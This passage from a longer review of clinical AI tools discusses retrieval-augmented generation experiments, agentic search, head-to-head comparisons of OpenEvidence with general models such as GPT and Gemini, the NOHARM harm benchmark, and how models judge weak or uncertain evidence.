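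More was lost when the models selected passages to cite. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the must-have statements and those Llama cited covered 22.1%, compared with 40.7% for all the passages available to them. Llama also gave many more unverifiable references than GPT-4o.

The answers also got worse. The share of GPT-4o's responses with no false statement fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it. That is 12 more responses out of 200 with at least one false statement, though chance could account for part of the increase. The experts agreed only moderately on what was factual (0.512 on a scale that works like Fleiss' kappa), but each expert judged all four responses to a given question, so a strict or lenient expert would have affected both conditions alike. The average share of must-have content in the responses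 also fell, by up to 5.3 percentage points.

Two of the errors show how a retrieved passage can cause a mistake. GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study in which volunteers had taken 400 mg. The study was about how the body absorbs and clears the drug and did not address which dose is safe. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, presumably from Wikipedia, and Llama used some of them in its answer.

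These examples fit the wider pattern, in which statements that cited irrelevant passages were less often true. The models also left out must-have facts more often when no supporting passage had been retrieved or cited, even facts that the same model had included when answering without retrieval. A model given 16 passages seems to write about what is in them and leave out some facts it could have included without them.

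The study did not test OpenEvidence or any other commercial product, and those products may search much better than the system it tested. Another limit is that GPT-4o extracted the must-have statements for the exam questions from experts' explanations. When a medical student repeated the selection for seven questions, the student and GPT-4o agreed on 80.9% of the statements.

### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then tested a fix for each of the two weak steps. To improve the search, they used query reformulation. The model first answers the question without searching, and the software uses that draft, including its reasoning, as the search query. A draft names possible diagnoses and the findings that distinguish them, so it resembles the needed passages more closely than the original question does.

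The other repair, evidence filtering, removes irrelevant passages before they reach the answering model. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 expert-labelled pairs of questions and passages to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a passage contains supporting evidence. The filter checks the top 256 passages and keeps the highest-ranked ones that pass. If none pass, the answering model responds without any passages. The filter still makes many errors, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o without special training.

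Compared with no retrieval, conventional retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions by 2.1 percentage points, filtering alone by 3.9, reformulation alone by 4.8, and filtering and reformulation together by 6.6. The table gives the results for all nine models, from the least to the most accurate without retrieval. The right-hand columns are for *JAMA* Clinical Challenges, 1,278 published cases that ask for a diagnosis or the best next step, which Kim and colleagues ran on only four of the models.

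| Model | Question sets: no retrieval | Conventional | Both repairs | *JAMA* cases: no retrieval | Conventional | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 | 55.1% | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 | 65.5% | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 | – | – | – |
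| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 73.2% | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 | 85.4% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Every model did better with the repairs than with conventional retrieval, but not always better than with no retrieval. GPT-5.4 got 85.4% of the *JAMA* cases right without retrieval, 80.4% with conventional retrieval, and 84.4% with the repairs.

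Retrieval did help the smaller models with real patients' records. Kim and colleagues gave the two Llama models the notes from 2,019 hospital skin consultations and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. With the repairs, the top-ranked diagnosis matched one in the patient's file 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval for Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.3 points for Llama-3.1-70B. Conventional retrieval alone accounted for 8.2 of the 10.5 points. But in a blinded review of 40 of the records, Llama-3.1-8B missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases whichever method it used.

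To check whether the repairs had fixed their intended steps, experts annotated the top eight passages for each of 27 *JAMA* cases. With the repairs, precision rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, coverage from 33.6% to 41.1%, and citation precision from 49.0% to 63.7%, which left more than a third of the cited passages irrelevant. The number of cases with no relevant passage did not improve (six with the repairs, five without), although 27 cases are too few to detect a small change.

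Reformulating a query around the model's draft answer works when the draft is roughly right, but when it is wrong, the search returns passages about the wrong disease. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection, but the model's draft favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood virus. The software therefore searched for parvovirus and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis. Passages about the wrong disease may also make the mistake look well supported, which is a particular danger for clinicians who consult the tool because a case is puzzling.

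### Why stronger models gain less

Kim and colleagues suggest that the best models have already learned most of what standard medical collections contain and public tests cover. Retrieved passages add little for these models, and irrelevant ones can still cause errors. The team also checked for signs that the models had memorised the test questions, which would make retrieval look less useful than it is. Excluding the few suspect questions did not materially change the results.

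Arithmetic probably explains part of the pattern too. Imagine that retrieval corrects 20% of the answers a model would have got wrong and spoils 5% of those it would have got right. A model that starts at 55% gains 9 points and loses just under 3. A model that starts at 85% has far fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, so it gains 3 points and loses just over 4. If *a* is the accuracy without retrieval, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *s* the share of right answers spoiled, then:

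change in accuracy = c(1 − a) − sa

The change is zero when a = c / (c + s), which is 80% with these invented rates. In the table, the gains on the question sets turn into losses between 76% and 78%. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy with retrieval even if it is no easier to mislead than a weak one. As models improve, retrieval will have to spoil fewer answers to remain useful for questions like these.

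*MRAG* (2026), which tests retrieval on medical tasks in English and Chinese, reports the opposite, that larger models benefit more. Older MedRAG results suggest how both findings could be true. PMC-LLaMA, a small medical model that could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, gained 0.5 points from retrieval, while GPT-3.5 gained 10.9 and GPT-4 gained 6.5. Models in the middle may gain the most because the weakest may be unable to use the passages and the strongest may not need them.

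Hospitals with a strong model may still need retrieval. Kim and colleagues argue that it matters most for recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and the patient's records. No model can have learned these in training, and tests like theirs rarely include them. The argument is sound, but their experiments don't test it.

In these studies, the best evidence that retrieval helps with questions about particular papers comes from the 2024 MedRAG experiments with GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues asked the model 7,663 questions, some from medical exams and some about the findings of published research. On the three sets of exam questions, which test textbook knowledge, retrieval lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. With the same index, retrieval raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from individual research papers. This was close to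 a best case because the index contained the abstracts behind the questions, and PubMedQA questions closely follow the wording of their papers. A nurse who asks about a new local protocol in her own words may not get such a close match.

### Searching more than once

In agentic retrieval, the language model reads the first search results, identifies what is missing, and writes a new query. It repeats this until it has enough information or reaches a limit. Kim and colleagues did not test this kind of system, but several teams did in 2026.

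Huang and colleagues' system, SEMA-RAG, answered the pneumonia question correctly. It first listed the parts of the question that limit the answer, including "hospital day 7". When its first search returned passages that did not distinguish between bacteria by length of stay, it searched again for the difference between pneumonia caught inside and outside hospital, and found the passage it needed. Across five models and five sets of questions, SEMA-RAG scored an average of 6.5 points more than the best alternative for each model, with gains from 2.7 to 13.0. The largest gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 65.1% on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, which is lower than the score for the small open model Qwen3-8B in another of the 2026 studies.

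*From Conflict to Consensus* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of searching from the effect of thinking for longer. Its system, MA-RAG, has the model write eight answers to the same question and searches for evidence on the points where they disagree. It raised Qwen3-8B's average score on seven tests from 55.4% to 62.2%. Of those 6.8 points, 3.3 came from letting the model revise its answers without searching, 1.9 from retrieval and 1.6 from sorting the earlier answers so that the best came first. Studies that compare an agentic system with a single quick answer therefore attribute to search some gains that come from the extra reasoning.

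Searching on disagreements might also have helped with the child who had ehrlichiosis. If even one of eight drafts had suggested a tick-borne infection, the system would have had a reason to search for evidence on it. This method would not have helped if all eight had agreed on parvovirus.

The timing of the search also seems to matter. Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 862 questions that most models get wrong. It answered 23.4% correctly without retrieval, 23.7% when the system searched before the model started reasoning, and 26.3% when a separate critic first looked for gaps in the model's reasoning and the system then searched to fill them. The gain from searching after the critic was about 25 more correct answers than without retrieval, but each method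 was run only once. In a test of live web search on 100 MedQA questions, the scores were 36% without search, 41% with an early search and 47% with a search after the critic.

The web results need some caution, because an agent that searches the web may find the exam's answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked what such agents read while answering six sets of medical questions. The agents often found answers to questions from the oldest and most widely copied sets. Tongyi DeepResearch opened a page that gave the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. The team estimates that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. SEMA-RAG and MA-RAG searched closed collections,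 so their results are less exposed to this problem.

More searching doesn't always improve accuracy. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) reports that a small model scored 84% on MedQA by itself, 79% when it could search in a simple loop and 87% after training in how to search. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, an older system that always ran three rounds of searches scored 74.8% on MedQA, while the same model without retrieval scored 77.5%.

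Gains also level off quickly as rounds are added. MA-RAG averaged 57.5% with one round, 61.5% with two, 62.1% with four and 62.2% with eight. One likely reason is that later searches keep finding the same documents. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 searches made in sequence by an agent working on general, non-medical questions. On average, 7.6 of the top ten results were new in the second search, but only 3.9 from the eighth search onwards.

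Long chains of searches also give an early mistake more chances to spread. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied general knowledge questions rather than medical ones, distinguishes sensible queries that fail to find the right document from queries based on bad reasoning. Rewording the query may fix a failed search, but when the reasoning is at fault, as in the ehrlichiosis case, the system has to return to the point where it went wrong and make a new plan. Software that located the first error and restarted from there corrected 21.8% of one agent's failed attempts, compared with 12.2% for running everything again.

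Extra rounds take time, which is scarce at the point of care. SEMA-RAG needed 9.5 seconds and about 19,500 tokens per question, compared with 3.2 seconds and 2,300 tokens for a single search. MA-RAG took 71 seconds on a set of hard questions that the model alone answered in under six seconds. OpenEvidence's fast default model has little time for repeated searching, so its slower modes may be better when a quick answer does not seem to address the question.

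Nearly all of these tests used multiple-choice questions and models weaker than GPT-5.4, so they don't show whether agentic retrieval would turn that model's losses into gains. *DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real use. It tests an agentic system, built at the US National Institutes of Health, that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each and screens the studies it finds by stated criteria. Eleven biomedical experts supplied 100 questions from their own fields and graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They rated 77 of the system's answers highly accurate, compared with 69 for the best of three commercial systems (OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google's AI Mode). The gap was wider for the relevance of the references, at 81 to 59. But only 24 of the questions were clinical, and more than half were about basic biology.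 The study also had no single-search system for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the result came from repeated searching and how much from screening.

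## Choosing between a specialised clinical tool and a general model with web search

In June 2026, two research teams published studies comparing OpenEvidence with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both studies used questions that clinicians had asked at work, and physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. All three general models did better than OpenEvidence in one study and worse in the other.

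### The hospital's questions

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) uses 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into the hospital's private GPT service during routine care. The study included Google's AI Overview, the free summary above ordinary search results, as a baseline. Twelve US physicians graded the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three grading each answer.

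The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written scoring rules. A panel of three AI models graded the responses, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores.

| System | Physicians' mean rating (1–4) | Queries refused | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
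| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 77.0% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | – |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 61.3% |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20), although most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than any single grade.

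OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84. Graders could add optional notes to their scores, and the researchers sorted the notes on low-scoring answers by type of complaint. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers and 12 of the 33 about missing safety information. It received 4 complaints about factual errors, compared with 3 each for GPT and Claude and 1 for Gemini. These counts are only a rough guide because not every grader had to leave notes, but they suggest that physicians objected mostly to omissions and poor organisation in OpenEvidence's answers.

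UpToDate Expert AI's low average may largely reflect its refusals. If the graders gave each refusal the minimum score of 1, the answers it wrote would have averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's. A clinician might reasonably prefer a tool that answers four questions in five well and declines the fifth, if there is time to look elsewhere.

The physicians also flagged harmful content and made-up claims, and the systems did not differ significantly on either. But with only 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

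### OpenEvidence's questions

Feng and colleagues used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. The graders were 149 practising US physicians, who each saw questions from their own specialty. They compared answers from a random pair of systems side by side and, on each of five measures, chose the better answer or rated the two about equal. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

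The main result is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

For example, graders found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and equally accurate in 40.3%. The win difference for that pair is 45.0 − 14.7, or 30.3 percentage points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three, for graders who saw the text without citations. A system that won and lost equally often would score zero.

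| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

A win difference measures how often graders preferred an answer, but not how strongly. When Feng and colleagues counted only the comparisons where a grader called one answer "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points, which means much of its advantage came from slight preferences. Claude scored +2.8 and Gemini +0.2 on the same count.

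The graders in this table rated source quality without seeing a reference list, so they had to rely on the guidelines and trials mentioned in the text, or perhaps on a general impression of the answer. A separate group of 49 physicians did see the citations, and OpenEvidence's lead in their ratings grew to 59.3 points on source quality and 59.7 on ease of verification. The second rating reflects how easy the physicians thought an answer would be to verify, not whether they opened the sources and found that they supported it.

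### Why the results disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of clinicians' questions | NYU Langone's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12, with no reported matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Method | Each answer rated alone | Two answers compared |
| Presentation | Each system's own format | One format for all |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Through the website | Through a direct software connection |
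| When the systems answered | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Web search for general models | On | On |

Each study took its questions from users of the type of product that performed better in that study. Clinicians may use a hospital chatbot and OpenEvidence for different jobs, and OpenEvidence's makers have tuned it for the questions its users ask. Several of the published examples are short factual questions, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass.

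The question source can't fully explain the reversal, though, because both teams also used HealthBench. On 187 HealthBench questions, Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points. AI graders alone probably don't explain the reversal either, because AI models that judged Feng and colleagues' answer pairs generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best.

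Matching graders to topics should make their judgements of accuracy more reliable, because a kidney specialist is more likely than a general physician to notice a wrong dose in an answer about dialysis. But specialists may be poor judges of what a non-specialist would find useful, and a large share of OpenEvidence's questions come from people asking about topics outside their own field.

Side-by-side comparisons magnify small differences in ratings. If Gemini's answer is slightly better every time, it might average 3.6 to the other system's 3.4 on a four-point scale but win every comparison. Such small differences seem to be common. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), a vendor's survey of 1,315 side-by-side evaluations, physicians called the preferred answer "nearly the same" or a "bit better" 67% of the time. Magnifying a difference shouldn't change which system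 wins, though.

The NYU team kept each product's own layout because that is how clinicians have to read the answers. Feng and colleagues instead put every answer into the same layout. They also connected directly to OpenEvidence's software, partly because copying from its website can damage formatting or cut off text. OpenEvidence's main weakness in the NYU study was clarity, so a uniform layout could have removed much of its disadvantage.

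Answer length explains GPT-5.5's fall from second place to last better than it explains OpenEvidence's lead. Graders tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. In the few comparisons where its answer was longer, its accuracy score was +2.1. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Gemini's and Claude's, and its score was positive both when its answer was longer (+35.9) and when it was shorter (+17.2).

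Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.38 points higher than OpenEvidence in the first study and lower in the second, so newer general models can't explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but it has no public version numbers that could confirm this.

The most plausible explanation is a combination of the questions, the layout and changes to OpenEvidence. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed. They also can't show whether retrieval helps, because the general models could search the web in both. Testing that would require comparing the same model with and without retrieval, as in the experiments in the previous section.

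### Objections and replies

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the *Nature Medicine* paper and a public apology. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. According to OpenEvidence, the critical paper came after it refused the researchers' request for a software connection to power an in-house medical AI, which it considered a competing product. Eric Oermann, who led the study, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests according to the hospital's and the journal's policies. He declined to comment further.

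If the company's account is right, readers should have known about the request. A wish to build a rival could have affected which questions the researchers chose and which products they tested. It seems less likely to have affected the 12 physicians, who didn't know which system had written the answers.

OpenEvidence also objected to the use of HealthBench and MedQA, the set of licensing-exam questions, because general models may have seen the answers in training. The journal's peer reviewers had already raised this problem, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper. The first draft used only those two tests. OpenAI created HealthBench, a single OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model scored highest. One reviewer thought the flaws too serious for minor revisions. The team then added the 100 hospital queries, which had never been public, and replaced the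 single AI grader with a panel of models from three companies. In the final round, the team agreed with the reviewer that the physicians' ratings were the main evidence and HealthBench was supplementary.

The same reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The authors refused, arguing that a wordy or confusing answer is a real fault in a product. That is reasonable for choosing a product, but it makes the study a poor test of what the underlying systems know. They also conceded that they had not assessed the quality of the citations, which are a main reason to use a specialised tool.

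UpToDate's publisher complained that the study's sample was small, that nobody outside the team could reproduce the study, and that it had no proper clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers released their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, so other specialists can regrade the answers.

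Their study has a more obvious conflict of interest. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the graders. It emailed 12,000 physicians; 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Physicians who reply to an email from OpenEvidence may like the kind of answer it gives, even when they can't see its name.

The authors reply that none of them is affiliated with the company, that they fixed the analysis plan in advance, and that the statistician didn't know which system was which. They also separated graders with an OpenEvidence account from those without one. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among its users and by 22.6 points among non-users, so familiarity may explain part of the lead but not all of it. The non-users who replied may still have differed from those who ignored the email. An independent team could test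 that by giving the publicly available answers to a new group of graders.

### Counting harmful recommendations

In both studies, physicians judged how good an answer was. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, instead checked which recommendations and omissions could hurt a patient. They used 100 written consultations at Stanford in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Across these cases, they listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated whether each action would do more good than harm and how serious a mistake about it would be.

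In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted the next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead slowly after giving drugs to dampen the reaction.

Advice like Gemini's is an error of commission: it recommends something harmful. In the first version of the study, which covered 31 models, 76.6% of severe errors were instead errors of omission, in which the model failed to recommend something the patient needed. The best model made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst in more than 20%. Recommending nothing at all would have led to at least one severe error in about 29% of cases, which is worse than any of the models.

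The first version did not clearly favour either kind of tool. LiSA, a specialised system from the medical publisher AMBOSS, did not differ significantly from several general models on severe errors. In a revised version in July 2026, Wu and colleagues compared the general models with four specialised tools, which AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies as LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. They found that several of the specialised tools outperformed the leading general models. The main score is higher when a plan includes the right actions and leaves out the wrong ones, and a severe item counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

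Part of the specialised tools' advantage seems to come from the instructions vendors build into them. The general models did best when the researchers told them to write a complete plan, while many of the specialised tools did better without that prompt. Specialised tools were also more consistent when the researchers added background details that shouldn't change the advice. A clinician who types a bare question into a general model may therefore get a less complete answer than the model could give. This could also have lowered the general models' performance in Feng and colleagues' study, which used only limited instructions.

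NOHARM's harm figures are probably much higher than a physician would estimate from reading the same answers, because an AI grader compares each answer with a long list and counts most unmentioned items as omissions. A doctor may order an obvious blood test even if the answer doesn't mention it. The grader's judgments matched physicians' about as well as physicians' matched one another's. The grader did not assess citations. The team could run automated tests only on clinical products whose makers granted access, so the results provide little evidence about UpToDate.

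The companies drew different conclusions from the revised study. Doximity announced that its tool had outranked OpenEvidence and the general models, and AMBOSS that LiSA was the most accurate and complete clinical AI. OpenEvidence (2026) advised taking the benchmark "with a grain of salt" and pointed instead to the study's randomised experiment with 101 physicians. When these physicians could use any resource, they chose OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their answers and all other outside AI products combined for 19.8%.

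Those percentages correspond to 45 and 40 of 202 answers. They leave out the GPT-5.4 chat window that the researchers provided. The study reports that 72 physicians used this chat on 222 cases. Each physician had two cases in the part of the experiment that assigned the chat, which accounts for at most 144. In the other 78 or more, physicians must have been free to use any tool, so they chose the supplied chat more often than OpenEvidence. The chat was already open in front of them, so either figure is a weak measure of preference.

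The same experiment gives a better reason to use some AI tool. Access to AI significantly improved the physicians' written plans, although the study did not track patient outcomes. Many physicians barely used the chat, and those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone.

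### Why exam scores no longer help

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that a model called Darwin had scored 100% on MedQA. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that this was the first perfect score and that the company released three other new models to clinicians at the same time. Three months earlier, the company had criticised the NYU team for using MedQA.

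MedQA scores are now too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. In the *Nature Medicine* study, Gemini answered all but 13 of 500 questions correctly (97.4%). The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a rival with 98% would not be clearly better. A few ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key can change the ranking. Some models may also have been trained on the answers or retrieved them from the web.

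OpenEvidence scored 89.6% in the same study, and its larger gap with the general models may partly reflect the age of its answers. The researchers collected its exam answers as early as September 2025 and those of the general models in February 2026.

An exam question also supplies the relevant facts and a short list of options, one of which is right. A clinician has to decide which facts matter, and the right response may involve several actions. In the first version of NOHARM, MedQA scores did not correlate significantly with a model's safety or completeness, only with its tendency to avoid recommendations of doubtful value.

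Licensing exam scores can hide differences that harder tests reveal. Boing Boing describes an unpublished study from December 2025, first reported by NBC News, in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45 of 100 tougher medical questions correctly. The company had already claimed a perfect score on the US licensing exam. Without published details, readers cannot tell how fair the questions were or how other systems would have done. The result also predates the new models, so it is better evidence of the weakness of exam scores than of OpenEvidence's current performance.

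Few tests cover newer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Doximity Ask came first in the July run of NOHARM, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Those general models are newer than any in the two June studies. None of these comparisons includes the models OpenEvidence released in September.

### Which tool for which question

A specialised tool is the better first choice for a quick question that a guideline or drug reference should answer. It handles a bare question well, and physicians found OpenEvidence's sources stronger and its answers easier to verify. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician and senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, but rewrites the question for a general model when he wants a second opinion on a difficult case.

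The evidence for the second half of that habit is mixed. NOHARM's cases were puzzling enough for a primary-care doctor to consult a specialist, yet specialised tools did better on them than general models. The case for a general model is stronger when the clinician can give it a full account of the patient and ask for a complete plan, or when the task resembles those that NYU's clinicians brought to their hospital's service. Its answers may also be easier to read, although Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, prefers OpenEvidence partly for its layout.

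UpToDate Expert AI suits a clinician who wants answers drawn only from articles written by human experts and who doesn't mind that it sometimes refuses to answer. The evidence against it is limited, because only one of the three studies included it and its refusals may explain its low score there.

Privacy can outweigh small differences in quality. The NYU clinicians used a version of GPT that the hospital had set up to comply with US health-privacy law. By contrast, according to Boing Boing, the hospital network MaineHealth tells its doctors not to enter identifiable patient information into OpenEvidence. In a difficult case, a clinician may get more help from an approved tool that can be given the full history than from a slightly better one that can't.

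Cost matters less for individuals in the United States, where OpenEvidence is free, than for hospitals and for clinicians elsewhere. The NYU team put the price of the UpToDate package with AI at about $699 a year. At the GPT-5.2 prices they list, a question with 20,000 tokens of search results and a 1,000-token answer would cost about 5 cents, or about $24 a year for 40 questions a month. These figures exclude charges for searching and for the model's hidden reasoning, and a hospital would also have to pay to build and maintain the service.

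When a mistake would be serious, it makes sense to ask both kinds of tool. Wu and colleagues found that a model improved a plan by an average of 2.6 percentage points more when it reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. The gain depended on having a strong model do the final review, and a weak reviewer could make a good plan worse. For clinicians, a second query is often most useful when the two answers disagree, because the disagreement shows which claim to look up first.

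## When few or weak studies exist

Retrieval tools cannot find studies that nobody has done. In Low and colleagues' test, physicians judged only 8.7% of OpenEvidence's answers to novel questions actionable. Many other questions have been studied only in one small trial or a few flawed ones, and the way these tools work makes that weakness hard to see.

The search returns the passages that most resemble the question, even if none of them helps answer it. Setting a minimum similarity score may not filter out the unhelpful ones, because similarity mostly reflects the topic. For example, a paper on colchicine for gout may score well on a question about colchicine for constipation. Retrieving more passages per question doesn't help much either. When Kim and colleagues tried this, coverage of the needed facts rose only gradually and the share of irrelevant passages grew.

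The language model then writes an answer from whatever it receives, because developers train it to be helpful, which usually means answering. Its sentences are equally fluent whether they summarise one study of 120 people or ten trials with thousands.

### One small trial, three wordings

Suppose researchers give a new drug to 60 patients and a placebo to another 60. Six of the treated patients have a stroke, compared with 12 in the placebo group. The relative risk is (6/60) / (12/60) = 0.50. To get the 95% interval, statisticians work with the logarithm of the relative risk:

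standard error = √(1/6 − 1/60 + 1/12 − 1/60) ≈ 0.465

95% interval = e^(ln 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.465) ≈ 0.20 to 1.25

If 20 of every 100 untreated patients have a stroke, this interval corresponds to anywhere from 4 to 25 strokes per 100 treated patients.

A fair summary is that the drug's effect is uncertain. It may reduce strokes, but one small trial can't rule out that it does nothing or causes some harm. "The drug halves the risk of stroke" would present the best estimate as settled, when three more strokes among treated patients would have changed it to 0.75. "The drug has no effect" would also be wrong, because the interval includes a halving and even an 80% reduction as well as 1, which means no difference. GRADE raters would lower the certainty for imprecision, probably by two levels with only 18 strokes in total, so even a flawlessly run trial of this size would provide low-certainty evidence.

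Suppose ten trials of this size all had the same result. The relative risk would still be 0.50, but the interval would narrow to 0.37–0.67, so "halves the risk" would be a reasonable summary. A tool that prints only "reduced strokes by 50%" gives the same answer in both situations.

### Whether models reach the reviewers' conclusions

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind published Cochrane reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each asks how an outcome differs between two treatments, and the model chooses "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The models receive the right abstracts, or the full articles where these are free to reuse, and don't have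 to search for them, so a wrong answer means the model misjudged the evidence.

DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Random guessing would score about 20%. All the models failed on 53 of the questions.

The models did best when the reviewers had concluded "higher" or "lower" and worst when the conclusion was "uncertain effect". Even the better models seldom chose "uncertain effect", and they often confused it with "no difference". Accuracy also fell with each step down in the certainty of the evidence. Polzak and colleagues cite earlier research that found models tend to sound overconfident and that training on human feedback makes this worse.

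One question asked whether infection rates differed between daily Covid-19 testing and ten days of isolation for people exposed at school. The only trial estimated a rate ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. Every model got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference". It also relied on the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question asked about all infections.

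Polzak and colleagues then prompted the models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall performance dropped by nearly 20%.

The scoring sometimes penalized models unfairly for being cautious. If a review reported "no significant difference", the annotators recorded the correct answer as "no difference", which is the same mistake as saying that the drug in the small trial has no effect. In another question, two studies of surgical drains gave conflicting results on fluid collections. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and was marked wrong because the reviewers' combined analysis had found no significant difference. The answer key may therefore explain some of the confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect". The models also date from early 2025 or before, and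 newer ones may do better.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on a freer task, writing the conclusion of a meta-analysis. It used 81 meta-analyses covering 2,250 studies. Three AI judges compared each conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5. The table shows three of the seven models.

| What the model received | Gemini Flash 2.5 | o4-mini | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
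| Title only | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Title only, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.77 |
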